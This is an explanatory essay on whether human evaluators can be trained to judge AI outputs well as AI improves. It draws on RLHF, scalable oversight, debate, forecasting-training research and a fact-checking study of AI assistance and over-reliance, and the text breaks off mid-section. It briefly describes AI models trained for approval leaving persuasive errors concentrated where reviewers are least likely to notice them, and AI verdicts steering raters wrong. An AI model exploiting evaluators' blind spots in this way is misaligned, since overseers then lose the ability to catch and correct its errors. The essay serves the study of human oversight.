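# Can People Be Trained to Judge AI Outputs as AI Improves?

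## What it would mean for an evaluator to improve

An evaluator is a person who judges whether an AI output is correct, safe or good. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, depend on evaluators at several points. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Raters compare a model's answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences, and then adjust the first model until it produces answers that the reward model scores highly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a safety plan from Google DeepMind, explains that people find it easier, faster and cheaper to judge an answer than to write a good one. But the model also picks up the raters' mistakes. A tired rater who cannot follow a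 long answer may prefer it simply because it is long, and the model then learns to write long answers.

Training is only one place where human judgment enters. People also choose the data that models learn from, audit finished systems and monitor them while they work, as Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out in *AI alignment is a human problem*. AI models now do much of the routine grading in tests of other AI models, because human grading is "expensive and difficult to scale" (*Judge Reliability Harness*, 2026), but people still have to check the automated grader. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) sets out a procedure in which several experts first label the same responses without seeing one another's labels. The automated grader qualifies only if it reproduces their decisions closely enough, so any error the experts share becomes part of the standard it has to meet.

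### The fixed evaluator

All of this gets harder as AI improves, since outputs grow longer and more technical while the people checking them stay much the same. Leike (2023) graphed this problem in a talk titled *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. As AI progresses, it can do harder tasks, but the difficulty of the tasks that people can reliably evaluate "doesn't scale with AI progress". Leike expected RLHF to start failing once AI's tasks became too hard for people to evaluate reliably.

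His remedy was scalable oversight, also known as amplified oversight, which covers methods meant to let people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, usually with AI help. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight* (2022) defines the goal as "the ability to provide reliable supervision". Leike's example is a model that writes an entire code base. No reviewer will find every subtle bug in it, but if a second model points to a line and gives an input on which the program fails, the reviewer can check that claim fairly easily.

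The flat human line in Leike's graph is an assumption. If an evaluator's skill is fixed, only outside help can close the gap, so research plans focus on providing it. Shah and colleagues list two ways to strengthen human raters: AI assistance, and "hybridisation", or combining human and AI ratings or choosing between them. At OpenAI, Leike, Wu and Yeh worked on AI-written critiques and looked forward to assistants that would "take on all of the cognitive labor needed for evaluation", leaving people to state their preferences. The UK's AI Security Institute has a research agenda on the limits of human supervision, and its *Cognitive Science* page lists eight example problems under systematic human error. Nearly all are about pooling raters' answers or supplying AI help. None proposes training the raters, though one is about whether people can learn how long to spend on each choice. Economists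 make a similar assumption. *Artificial or Human Intelligence?* (2025) criticises studies of AI at work for starting with a fixed level of ability for each worker.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers "carefully selecting and training judges" alongside better interfaces and structured deliberation, and calls such measures "likely to be insufficient, as human judgement is fundamentally limited". The worry is fair, because advanced AI may produce arguments built on concepts that no person holds, and no course will fix that. But the paper doesn't estimate how much training could improve judges, and training could matter a good deal even if it is insufficient. Evaluators' own ability still matters when AI helps them because, as the paper explains, scalable oversight usually breaks a hard question into easier ones, and a person has to judge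 these, including some on which experts disagree.

### Superjudges

The idea of improving the judges is older than most of these plans. Irving and Askell (2019), then at OpenAI, argued for it in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. They focused on debate, a form of scalable oversight in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Developers would train the debaters only to win. The hope is that lies are harder to defend than to expose, which would make honesty the winning strategy.

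Whether debate helps depends on the judge. A capable judge can follow arguments they could never have come up with, and can drop a bias once a debater points it out. A judge who enjoys hearing their prejudices confirmed will reward the debater who confirms them, and training will then produce more of the same. Irving and Askell call debate an "amplifier". They guessed that it improves the verdict if the judge's ability is above some threshold and makes it worse otherwise, but they labeled this "only intuition". There could be a wide range of ability between the two outcomes, or the threshold could differ for every question, so that even strong judges fall short on many of them.

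In one informal trial, two people who knew theoretical computer science debated a technical question before a layperson, with one of them assigned to lie. The layperson misunderstood the question and picked the liar. The honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding, so never corrected it. In a second debate, on a different question, judges could interrupt and ask questions throughout, and every judge who saw it identified the honest side. These debates suggest that a judge's failures can be mundane and fixable, though two games among colleagues prove nothing about thresholds.

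If the threshold is real, it is a strong reason to care about training, because a small gain in skill could determine whether debate corrects or magnifies the errors of a judge near the threshold. The same gain changes little for a judge far above or below it.

Irving and Askell hoped researchers could "find, train, or assemble 'superjudges'", similar to the superforecasters of the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting study in which brief training in probability still helped a year or more later. Their seven questions for social scientists included whether people can be trained to judge better and whether skill at judging carries over from one field to another. The candidate training methods included peer review, practice, debiasing and argument mapping. Their paper inspired AISI's eight problems, but none of the eight is about training judges, and in 2026 Irving and other researchers called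 such training likely to be insufficient.

### Four routes to better verdicts

"Find, train, or assemble" groups methods that are worth distinguishing. An organisation that wants better evaluations can select better people, train the people it has, give them tools, or combine their verdicts. Each can improve the final ratings, but only training changes the evaluators themselves.

Selection raises evaluators' average performance by changing who does the judging. It needs a filter, which is hard to check without a set of questions with known answers. Subject knowledge may be the wrong filter. Irving and Askell cite evidence that expert political forecasters can do worse than non-experts.

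Condorcet's jury theorem provides a mathematical basis for combining verdicts. If eleven judges decide independently and each is right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 75% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 25% of the time, so voting amplifies bad judgment as well as good. The calculation fails if the judges share a bias, because their errors are then no longer independent. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) extends the idea to tasks beyond any single expert. Specialists who cannot name the right answer may still rule out a wrong one, and a statistical method turns many such partial labels into an estimate of accuracy.

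Human and AI judgments can also be combined, with mixed results so far. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) had 416 raters judge 3,957 items with known answers, ranging from factual questions to unsafe plans by AI agents. The human verdict was the most common answer among three raters. Unassisted people scored 62.5% and Anthropic's model Sonnet 65.3%. They often failed on different items, so a perfect rule for choosing between them would have reached 78.0%. No practical rule came close to that. Across 260 configurations, the best rule for each averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better of the human and AI judgments alone.

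In that study, the errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini had a correlation of 0.60, while human errors and model errors had a correlation of 0.41. A second AI model used as a checker is therefore more likely than a person to miss what the first one missed. This is one reason for people to develop their own skill, but it holds only as long as they keep judging for themselves.

In practice the four routes are easy to confuse. A company that drops its weakest raters in the same month it runs a training course will see average accuracy rise, and may credit the course. Similarly, if a study teaches people while also giving them a chatbot, it is hard to tell which one caused any improvement.

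### What a score with AI help can hide

Most studies of AI assistance report assisted accuracy, the share of judgments a person gets right while the help is available. It has two parts:

**Assisted accuracy = a·p + (1 − a)·r**

Here *a* is the AI's accuracy, *p* is the share of the AI's right answers that the person accepts, and *r* is the error-catching rate, the share of the AI's wrong answers that the person judges correctly.

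Suppose a person working alone is 60% accurate, both on questions the AI gets right and on those it gets wrong. With help from an AI that is right 90% of the time, they accept 95% of its right answers and catch 20% of its wrong ones. Their score rises to 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.20, or 87.5%, which is still below the 90% they would have scored by accepting every AI answer without reading it (the deference baseline). They also catch a third as many of the AI's errors as they did alone. If the AI were right 98% of the time and the person's habits stayed the same, their score would rise to 93.5% and the deference baseline to 98%.

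| Per 1,000 outputs | AI right 90% of the time | AI right 98% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts, person alone | 600 | 600 |
| Right verdicts, person with AI help | 875 | 935 |
| Right verdicts, accepting every AI answer | 900 | 980 |
| AI errors caught, person alone | 60 of 100 | 12 of 20 |
| AI errors caught, person with AI help | 20 of 100 | 4 of 20 |

To beat the deference baseline, a person has to reject more wrong answers than right ones. In the 90% case they reject 20 wrong answers and 45 right ones. In the 98% case they reject 4 wrong answers and 49 right ones. Beating the baseline gets harder quickly as the AI improves, because more of its answers are right and any of those can be rejected by mistake. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of human oversight, makes the related point that it is not easy to meaningfully help judges who can already see the output of an AI that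 is right most of the time.

The formula also makes the benefits of training harder to detect as AI improves, because the weight on *r* is 1 − *a*. Suppose a course restored the person's error-catching rate from 20% to 60%, with *p* unchanged. With the 90% AI, their score would rise from 87.5% to 91.5%, enough to pass the baseline. With the 98% AI, it would rise only from 93.5% to 94.3%, even though the skill most important to oversight had tripled. Studies therefore have to report *r* separately.

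Real data are less tidy than the example, partly because questions that an AI gets wrong tend to be hard for people too. In the study by Shi and colleagues, unassisted raters scored 62.5% overall but only 36.2% on the items that Gemini got wrong. In one form of assistance, Gemini split each task into parts and filled in those where its confidence was high. With this help, raters' overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but their accuracy on Gemini's errors fell to 21.8%. Gemini alone scored about 63%, so the assisted raters narrowly beat the deference baseline. The comparison is observational, and the Gemini answers used for scoring were not the exact advice that raters saw, but it clearly shows that overall accuracy can rise while accuracy on the AI's errors falls.

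### How help can wear skill away

Several mechanisms could produce such a loss, over different timescales. Automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is right and neglect evidence against it, lowers *r* immediately. The result is over-reliance, which means accepting wrong AI advice in cases the person would have judged better alone. Cognitive offloading, which means handing mental work to a tool, can be sensible on any given day, but it also removes practice. Over months or years, this may lead to deskilling, the loss of a skill that a person once had. An evaluator with automation bias may judge as well as before once the AI is switched off, but one who has lost the skill will not.

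In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make the strongest form of the case, that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial automation. She argued that the more a system does by itself, the less its operator practises, so the operator is least ready when the system fails. The 2026 paper adds that AI could create a feedback loop, in which weakened evaluators supply worse training data for the next model. It is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from earlier kinds of automation. But if it is even partly right, the flat line in Leike's graph is too optimistic, because human skill could decline.

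### Four tests of real improvement

A claim that evaluators have improved, as opposed to their scores, should pass four tests.

1. Unassisted accuracy rises. The researchers switch the help off, use new items, and compare the trained people with others who had no training, since people may do better on any test the second time.
2. The gain lasts. A difference measured ten minutes after a lesson may be gone in a month.
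3. The gain transfers to new material or to another field. AI systems change every few months, and an evaluator who has learned the quirks of one model may be lost with its successor.
4. People catch more of the AI's errors. The researchers have to report *p* as well, because a person who rejects everything catches every error and is of no use to anyone.

These tests need ground truth, answers that the experimenters know to be correct and the evaluator does not. This is a limitation because oversight matters most where nobody knows the correct answer. Leike described a way around it, in which experimenters plant a subtle flaw in a real AI answer and show people at random either the original or the flawed version, with or without help. A member of his audience pointed out that people might learn to detect signs of tampering instead of the flaw itself.

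### When practice produces skill

Psychologists have a fairly settled view of when training of any kind is likely to work. Kahneman, a longtime critic of expert judgment, and Klein, a longtime admirer of it, agreed on two conditions in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). The task must contain regular patterns, so that what a person can observe is a valid guide to the truth. The person must also be able to learn those patterns through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Larrick and Feiler's handbook chapter *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges "only under specifiable conditions".

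Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, although at first they could not explain how. Stock pickers do not meet them, because any public clue to a share's future value is already in its price. In "wicked" environments, people learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to be good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he spread the disease himself and made his predictions come true.

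Evaluating AI can fall into any of these categories. Someone who checks factual claims and learns the right answer a minute later is in roughly the nurses' position, while someone who rates answers all day and never learns which ratings were wrong is practicing without feedback. RLHF may even create a wicked environment because, as Bowkis and colleagues argue, when developers train a model to win human approval, the remaining errors are concentrated among those reviewers are least likely to notice. A fluent, confident style might indicate quality in one model but mislead reviewers in the next.

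Kahneman and Klein wrote about intuition, but an evaluator can also work slowly, by running the code or checking a proof line by line. Two of their warnings still apply. First, expertise is usually patchy. Auditors who are reliable on accounts receivable may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud, which is a reason to test whether skills transfer rather than assume they do. Second, confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, so evaluators' reports that a course sharpened their judgment are not enough to show that it did.

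## Forecasters taught to reason about probability

The best evidence that a short course can improve people's judgment comes from forecasting world politics. In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, began a series of tournaments in which five university-based teams competed to assign the most accurate probabilities to future events. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, used the tournaments to run experiments on its own forecasters. The psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock designed these experiments.

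### The experiment and the course

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the tournament's first two seasons. The project recruited volunteers through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs. All had at least a bachelor's degree, 83% were men, and their average age was 36. In the first season, 1,593 of them submitted probabilities directly, while others traded in prediction markets. The project paid volunteers for taking part regardless of their accuracy, so the reward for accuracy was a good score and a place on the leaderboard.

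A typical question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and forecasters could change their forecasts at any time.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to no training, "scenario training" or "probability training". They also randomly assigned people to work alone, alone while seeing the spread of others' forecasts, or in an online team. The training took about 45 minutes. Scenario training taught people to imagine more possible futures, use decision trees and avoid predicting too much change. Probability training taught them to start from base rates, average several estimates from polls, models or experts, and watch for overconfidence.

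A base rate is how often something happens in a class of similar cases. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the idea with the US assessment in 2003 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. About 13% of the world's countries, and about 17% of those in the Middle East, had nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Specific evidence about Iraq could have justified a much higher probability. But Chang and colleagues found no sign that analysts had started from a base rate, and policymakers took the assessment as certain.

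The project merged the two courses in the second season. It later added advice on updating (revising a forecast as evidence arrives) and a module on political reasoning. The course never took more than an hour.

### How the project scored a forecast

The project used the Brier score, which measures the distance between a forecast and what happened:

**Brier score = the sum, over all possible outcomes, of (probability given − result)²**

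The result is 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the others. Suppose a forecaster gives Berlusconi a 90% chance of going and a 10% chance of staying. If he goes, the score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)², or 0.02. If he stays, it is (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)², or 1.62. Zero is perfect, 2 is the worst possible score, and a forecaster who always says 50% on yes-or-no questions gets 0.5. The project averaged scores over the days a question was open, which rewarded people who reached the right answer early.

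The rule also rewards honesty. If a person believes an event has probability *p* and reports *q*, they should expect a score of 2*p*(1 − *q*)² + 2(1 − *p*)*q*², which is lowest when *q* equals *p*. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely should expect a score of 0.42 if they report 70% and 0.60 if they report 100%.

A good forecasting score depends on two skills, calibration and resolution. Calibration means that events given an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. Resolution means distinguishing events that will happen from those that won't. A person who forecasts the same base rate for every event can be perfectly calibrated but have no resolution.

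### What the training added

Trained forecasters beat untrained ones in all four seasons. Chang and colleagues report these average Brier scores for individual forecasters:

| Season | Untrained | Trained | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% (probability), 11% (scenario) |
| 2012–13 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 2013–14 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 2014–15 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

These gains are small in absolute terms. A forecaster who gave the correct side of every yes-or-no question a 54% probability would score 0.42, and one who gave it 56% would score 0.38. But the gains look respectable for an hour of training when compared with the differences between people, at roughly 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations after adjusting scores for question difficulty. Mellers and colleagues found that training improved both calibration and resolution, so the course did more than teach people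 to sound less certain.

Chang and colleagues' figures leave out anyone who attempted 30 questions or fewer. The groups in the first season began with about 177 people on average, but after this exclusion the untrained group had 152 people and the two trained groups had only 119 and 113. If weaker forecasters were more likely to drop out after training, the comparison would overstate the course's benefit. Dropout probably isn't the main explanation for the trained groups' better results, because Mellers and colleagues analysed nearly everyone who started the first season and also found a clear benefit.

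The gain lasted for a season of eight to ten months. The project trained forecasters at the start of the season and let them reopen the material whenever they liked. It didn't test whether a single lesson, without review, still helped several years later, although people sometimes describe the gain as lasting for years.

Practice without the course seems to have helped little. In the second season, untrained people who had already forecast for a year scored 0.39, the same as untrained newcomers. In the third season, untrained returning forecasters scored 0.36, slightly worse than the newcomers' 0.33. This is weak evidence, because the returning forecasters chose to come back and the groups were small. Still, it suggests that people may not learn much from exact feedback when it arrives months late and concerns a few dozen unrelated events.

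Effort within a season mattered more. Forecasters who revised their answers more often were more accurate, and in some seasons training encouraged people to revise more. In the third season, trained people made 4.3 forecasts per question and untrained people made 1.9. So part of the benefit came from getting people to return to questions, but not all of it. Mellers and colleagues still found an effect of training in the first two seasons after accounting for when and how often people forecast.

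The project never isolated which parts of the course worked. In the final season, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they had used. Forecasts that used base rates had better scores, while the political principles as a group made no detectable difference. But forecasters may have used base rates mainly on questions where a good one was available, and those questions may have been easier.

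### What teams and selection added

Training was the smallest of the three improvements that the project tested. After the first season it took the top 2% of forecasters, 60 people, called them "superforecasters" and put them in five teams of 12. Mellers and colleagues report average Brier scores for the second season, according to when in a question's life people made the forecast:

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
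|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ordinary team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Ordinary team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle weeks, training lowered the score of people working alone by 0.03, while putting untrained people in teams lowered theirs by 0.07. Superforecasters were a further 0.09 ahead of trained teams. The benefits of training and teamwork overlapped somewhat, as trained teams did slightly worse than untrained teams in the first week and no better in the last. A person may not need to know about base rates if a teammate brings one up.

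The project picked five superforecasters from each experimental condition, trained and untrained alike, so the course can't explain their success. Luck doesn't explain most of it either, because lucky forecasters would have fallen back towards the average the next year. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers, 2015) reports that the superforecasters did not fall back in either of two consecutive years.

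But selection wasn't the only possible reason for the superforecasters' lead. They also made 7.8 predictions per question, against 1.6 in ordinary teams, and had a flattering title and very able colleagues. The project didn't leave any equally strong forecasters in ordinary teams for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the 0.09 gap came from talent and how much from effort or good colleagues.

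An organisation can both select good forecasters and train them. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) links accuracy to cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness, as well as to training, teamwork and time spent. Chang and colleagues found that ability and training made largely separate contributions to accuracy, and after the first season they found no sign that the benefit of training depended on ability. Together, everything they measured explained only 10–20% of the variation in accuracy, so any test for picking good forecasters in advance would miss a great deal. The project found its best forecasters by watching them forecast for a year.

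### How well the precedent fits evaluators

This is the strongest precedent for training "superjudges" to oversee AI. The researchers randomised the training, the forecasters worked on new questions without AI help, and their answers were checked against what happened. The questions ranged from missile tests to the future of the eurozone, so people weren't just learning the quirks of one subject. Feedback was slow, but it fully met Kahneman and Klein's standard for clarity.

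Evaluators of AI outputs often never get that feedback, and a Brier score can't be calculated without a known outcome. Planting known flaws, as Leike suggested, would partly solve this if evaluators also gave the probability that each output is correct. But the scores would only measure how well evaluators judge outputs with the kind of flaw that was planted, which might not be the kind that matters.

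An evaluator can also earn a good Brier score while providing poor oversight. Suppose an AI is right 98% of the time and an evaluator, having learned about base rates, gives every answer a 98% chance of being correct. The evaluator is perfectly calibrated and can expect a Brier score of 0.04, yet has identified no errors. Oversight depends on resolution, specifically the ability to distinguish the few wrong answers from the rest. The project's training improved resolution, but on questions where errors were common.

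World events also differ from AI outputs because nobody designs them to win the approval of the people judging them. Politicians bluff, but a coup doesn't become more likely when forecasters think it implausible. The Good Judgment Project didn't test whether people can learn to spot the persuasive mistakes that RLHF may leave in AI outputs.

Evaluators have an easier job than forecasters in one respect, because chance affects every forecast, including good ones. Forecasters were asked whether there would be a lethal confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, in line with the base rate, and went lower as the deadline approached. Then a Chinese fisherman fatally stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer with a piece of broken glass. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of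 untrained people working alone, though their reasoning may well have been sound. A bug in a program is already there when the reviewer looks at it, so more skill or more time could reveal it.

### AI systems reach the level of superforecasters

AI has also caught up with the best-trained human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench scores AI systems on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. Some questions come from data series such as share prices, and others from prediction markets. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that in April 2026 superforecasters still led on the market questions by 80.3 to 75.8, on a scale where 50 is as good as a coin flip and 100 is perfect foresight. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July several AI systems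 had reached parity with them, and one from Cassi AI ranked above them on market questions.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the comparison in *Not So Fast*. The human scores date from a single exercise in 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts. This complaint is fair, since the project's own experiments showed how much teams help. The company also objects that AI systems may copy market prices, as GPT-4.5 did when its prompt included them. But *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of 527 forecasters on the benchmark, found that neither the AI systems nor the superforecasters reliably beat the market prices they were given. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* also noted that the benchmark compares a single AI with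 the median of a group of superforecasters, which is harder to beat than one typical member.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids relying on old human scores by running new contests between its professional forecasters and AI bots. These professionals are a strong human benchmark, though they are not the Good Judgment superforecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in the second quarter of 2025 the best bots, working as a team, trailed ten professionals by 20 points per question. They trailed by 1.25 points in spring 2026 and by 0.26 that summer, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Four professionals still finished ahead of every individual bot.

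The Good Judgment Project's course cut forecasting error by about a tenth, and later versions did no better than the early ones. The bots closed almost their whole gap with the professionals in about a year. Training that raises evaluators' skill once can delay the point when AI catches up with them, but on this evidence perhaps not by much.

### Forecasting AI itself

Superforecasters did less well when the subject was AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

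Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd, a writer on AI, predicted that AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026. His forecast was well above the average forecast of superforecasters, experts or the public, but AI reached 53% a year early.

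This is limited evidence, because Todd wrote the comparison himself and many of the misses had the same cause. Progress had sped up, so they amount to far fewer independent mistakes than the number of questions missed. Experts also made very large errors. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, yet OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them in September 2026. But most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or GDP.

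Still, the pattern of misses is consistent with a weakness in what the project taught. Base rates help when the future resembles the past, and a warning against predicting too much change is good advice in world politics, where most things stay the same from month to month. In AI, the same habits lead forecasters to predict too little progress. Todd explains that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the previous year's faster trend would continue, so he often chose a number halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. Averaging like this is sensible when unsure and is close to what the course recommends, but the fast trend continued. No one has tested whether trained forecasters made this mistake more often than untrained ones.

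Other evidence on transfer is more favorable to superforecasters. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, including superforecasters and subject experts, to forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. General forecasting skill apparently helped about as much as years of specialist knowledge.

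Todd's experience is somewhat encouraging for evaluators, who have to adjust to new models every few months. He says he had identified his mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts improved afterwards. This is consistent with the idea that people need feedback from the field they are judging as well as a general course in probability.

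## Fact-checkers rating chatbot answers for Google DeepMind

Unlike forecasters, who judge world events, participants in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) checked sentences written by Google's Gemini chatbot, with and without help from an AI fact-checker. Google DeepMind ran the study to find good ways of combining human and AI ratings, not to train people. But by the third wave of experiments, people working alone scored so much better than before that the most useful form of AI help no longer made a difference.

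### The task and the AI fact-checker

The researchers took 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to realistic user requests in late 2023 and early 2024. For each sentence, a rater saw the request and the full answer, could search the web, and decided whether the sentence was accurate. A sentence counted as accurate only if every factual claim in it was correct. In a typical example, a user asks why some lakes are green, and the rater checks a sentence about phosphorus and nitrogen fertilising algae.

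In a talk, *Scalable Oversight*, Bridgers said the researchers chose fact-checking because it is already hard for people and its right answers are more objective than judgments of quality or preference. Three people from a separate pool with special training in fact-checking labelled each sentence, and the majority label served as the ground truth. The raters under study came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid research. The researchers had screened them for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking. Each rater took a short tutorial and a quiz, then spent the rest of an hour rating.

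The AI fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the team had trained on human-written examples. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected verbatim quotes as evidence, explained what the evidence implied for each claim, and gave a verdict on the whole sentence. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and discarded runs with formatting errors, which left about 33. The most common verdict became the AI's answer, and the share of runs that agreed with it became the AI's confidence. For example, if 20 of 33 runs gave "accurate", the AI's confidence in that answer was 61%.

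### Routing by confidence

In the first wave, people rated all 1,918 sentences without help, with about five ratings per sentence. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, their majority vote 80.6%, and the AI 87.7%. If the raters' errors had been independent, a majority vote of five would have been right about 90% of the time, so the raters must often have made the same mistakes.

The AI was better overall, but not where it was unsure. This is what makes it possible to improve on the AI by sending some sentences to people:

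1. Run the AI on every sentence and record its verdict and confidence.
2. Choose a cut-off. Jain and colleagues used 62%.
3. Accept the AI's verdict wherever its confidence is above the cut-off.
4. Send the remaining sentences to people and use their majority vote.

The AI was above the cut-off on 1,638 sentences and right on about 92% of them. On the other 280 it was right only 60.5% of the time, while people were right 71.3% of the time. Giving those 280 to people raised the total to 89.3%. The size of the benefit follows from a simple formula:

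**Gain over the AI alone = share of items sent to people × (people's accuracy on those items − the AI's accuracy on them)**

Here that is 14.6% × 10.8 points, or about 1.6 points. The AI alone gave about 236 wrong verdicts, and routing removed about 30 of them.

The researchers chose the cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the result, which probably inflates it slightly. Routing also depends on the AI being less confident when it is wrong, which isn't guaranteed. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried the method on tasks that included science questions, long documents and the detection of deception. They chose their cut-offs on one set of items and tested them on another. Routing raised accuracy only from 68.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini alone to 69.3%. People were right and the AI was wrong on 8.9% of items, and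 the AI's confidence was little help in identifying those items. Routing slightly lowered accuracy on average in the later tests by Shi and colleagues, which also suggests that the gain in the Gemini study doesn't generalise easily.

### Ten ways of helping, or not helping

The second wave tested what kind of help people should get on the sentences where the AI's confidence was low. Of ten separate groups of raters, one worked without AI help, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's output, always with a warning that it could be misleading.

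On the 280 sentences, individual raters without help were right 67.3% of the time. Only one display clearly improved on that, raising accuracy to 73.3%. It showed the AI's search results and the quotes the AI had selected as evidence, but left out its reasoning, verdicts and confidence. Raters who saw the search results without the selected quotes were right 68.7% of the time, a gain over unaided raters that could easily be chance.

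The reason becomes clear when the sentences are split by whether the AI's own verdict was right:

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The last figure follows from the others in its row and the AI's 60.5% accuracy. Showing evidence helped raters when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdicts helped even more when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, raters did worse than random guessing. The warnings did not prevent this over-reliance. Showing verdicts with a confidence score also caused over-reliance. Showing the verdict alone had a weaker effect, which could have been due to chance.

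Raters were least accurate, at 64.9%, with a debate display, which showed one AI-written argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it wasn't. The display did not cause over-reliance, but it also didn't help when the AI was right. This was a poor test of debate, because the team hadn't trained the AI to argue both sides and the debate display had twice as much text as the next longest one. Many raters may have ignored it.

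Showing people several possible answers doesn't reliably fix over-reliance. Xu and colleagues showed people GPT-5-mini's two likeliest answers on questions where it had low confidence. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 points on questions the AI got right, but only 5.3 points on those it got wrong, which could be due to chance. Shi and colleagues offered up to three answers in random order. When the AI's top answer was wrong but another was correct, raters who picked from the list chose the correct one only 11% of the time on a test of lying by AI and 16% on a test of emotional intelligence.

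The harm can also be hard to detect afterwards. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 people labelled texts on subjective questions, some with suggestions from an AI model. The suggestions made people more confident but no faster, and moved their labels closer to the model's. Grading the model against those labels raised its score on some categories by as much as 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. An organisation that lets people approve AI labels and treats the result as ground truth could therefore greatly overestimate how good its AI is.

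The benefit of evidence is less certain than the harm of reasoning and verdicts. A difference as large as the one Jain and colleagues found for evidence would arise by chance about 2% of the time, but they compared nine displays with the same unassisted group. If none of the nine had any effect, the chance that at least one would differ this much is roughly one in five. They repeated the comparison with raters who could earn a bonus. Raters shown evidence again did better, by 72.4% to 68.9%, but this time the difference could have been chance. The harm from reasoning and verdicts showed up strongly both times.

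To get enough ratings for majority votes, the team then opened the evidence display to everyone who had taken part before. Routing the unsure sentences to these raters brought the total to 91.3%, two points higher than with unassisted raters in the first wave. But many of these raters may have had practice by then, which Jain and colleagues acknowledge could have contributed to the result.

### The third wave

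The team then tested four conditions on all 1,918 sentences. Raters worked alone, with evidence, with evidence plus reasoning and verdicts, or with all of these and the confidence score. Anyone in the rater pool could take part, including people who had been in earlier waves or had checked facts for other Google teams.

Individual raters working alone were now right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1% in the first wave, which closed 60% of the gap with the AI. On the 280 hard sentences they scored 74.1%, compared with 67.3% for unassisted raters in the second wave. This was also slightly better than second-wave raters did with evidence.

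Evidence no longer improved their accuracy. The fullest display, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence, lowered it from 74.1% to 70.0%. The totals after routing tell the same story:

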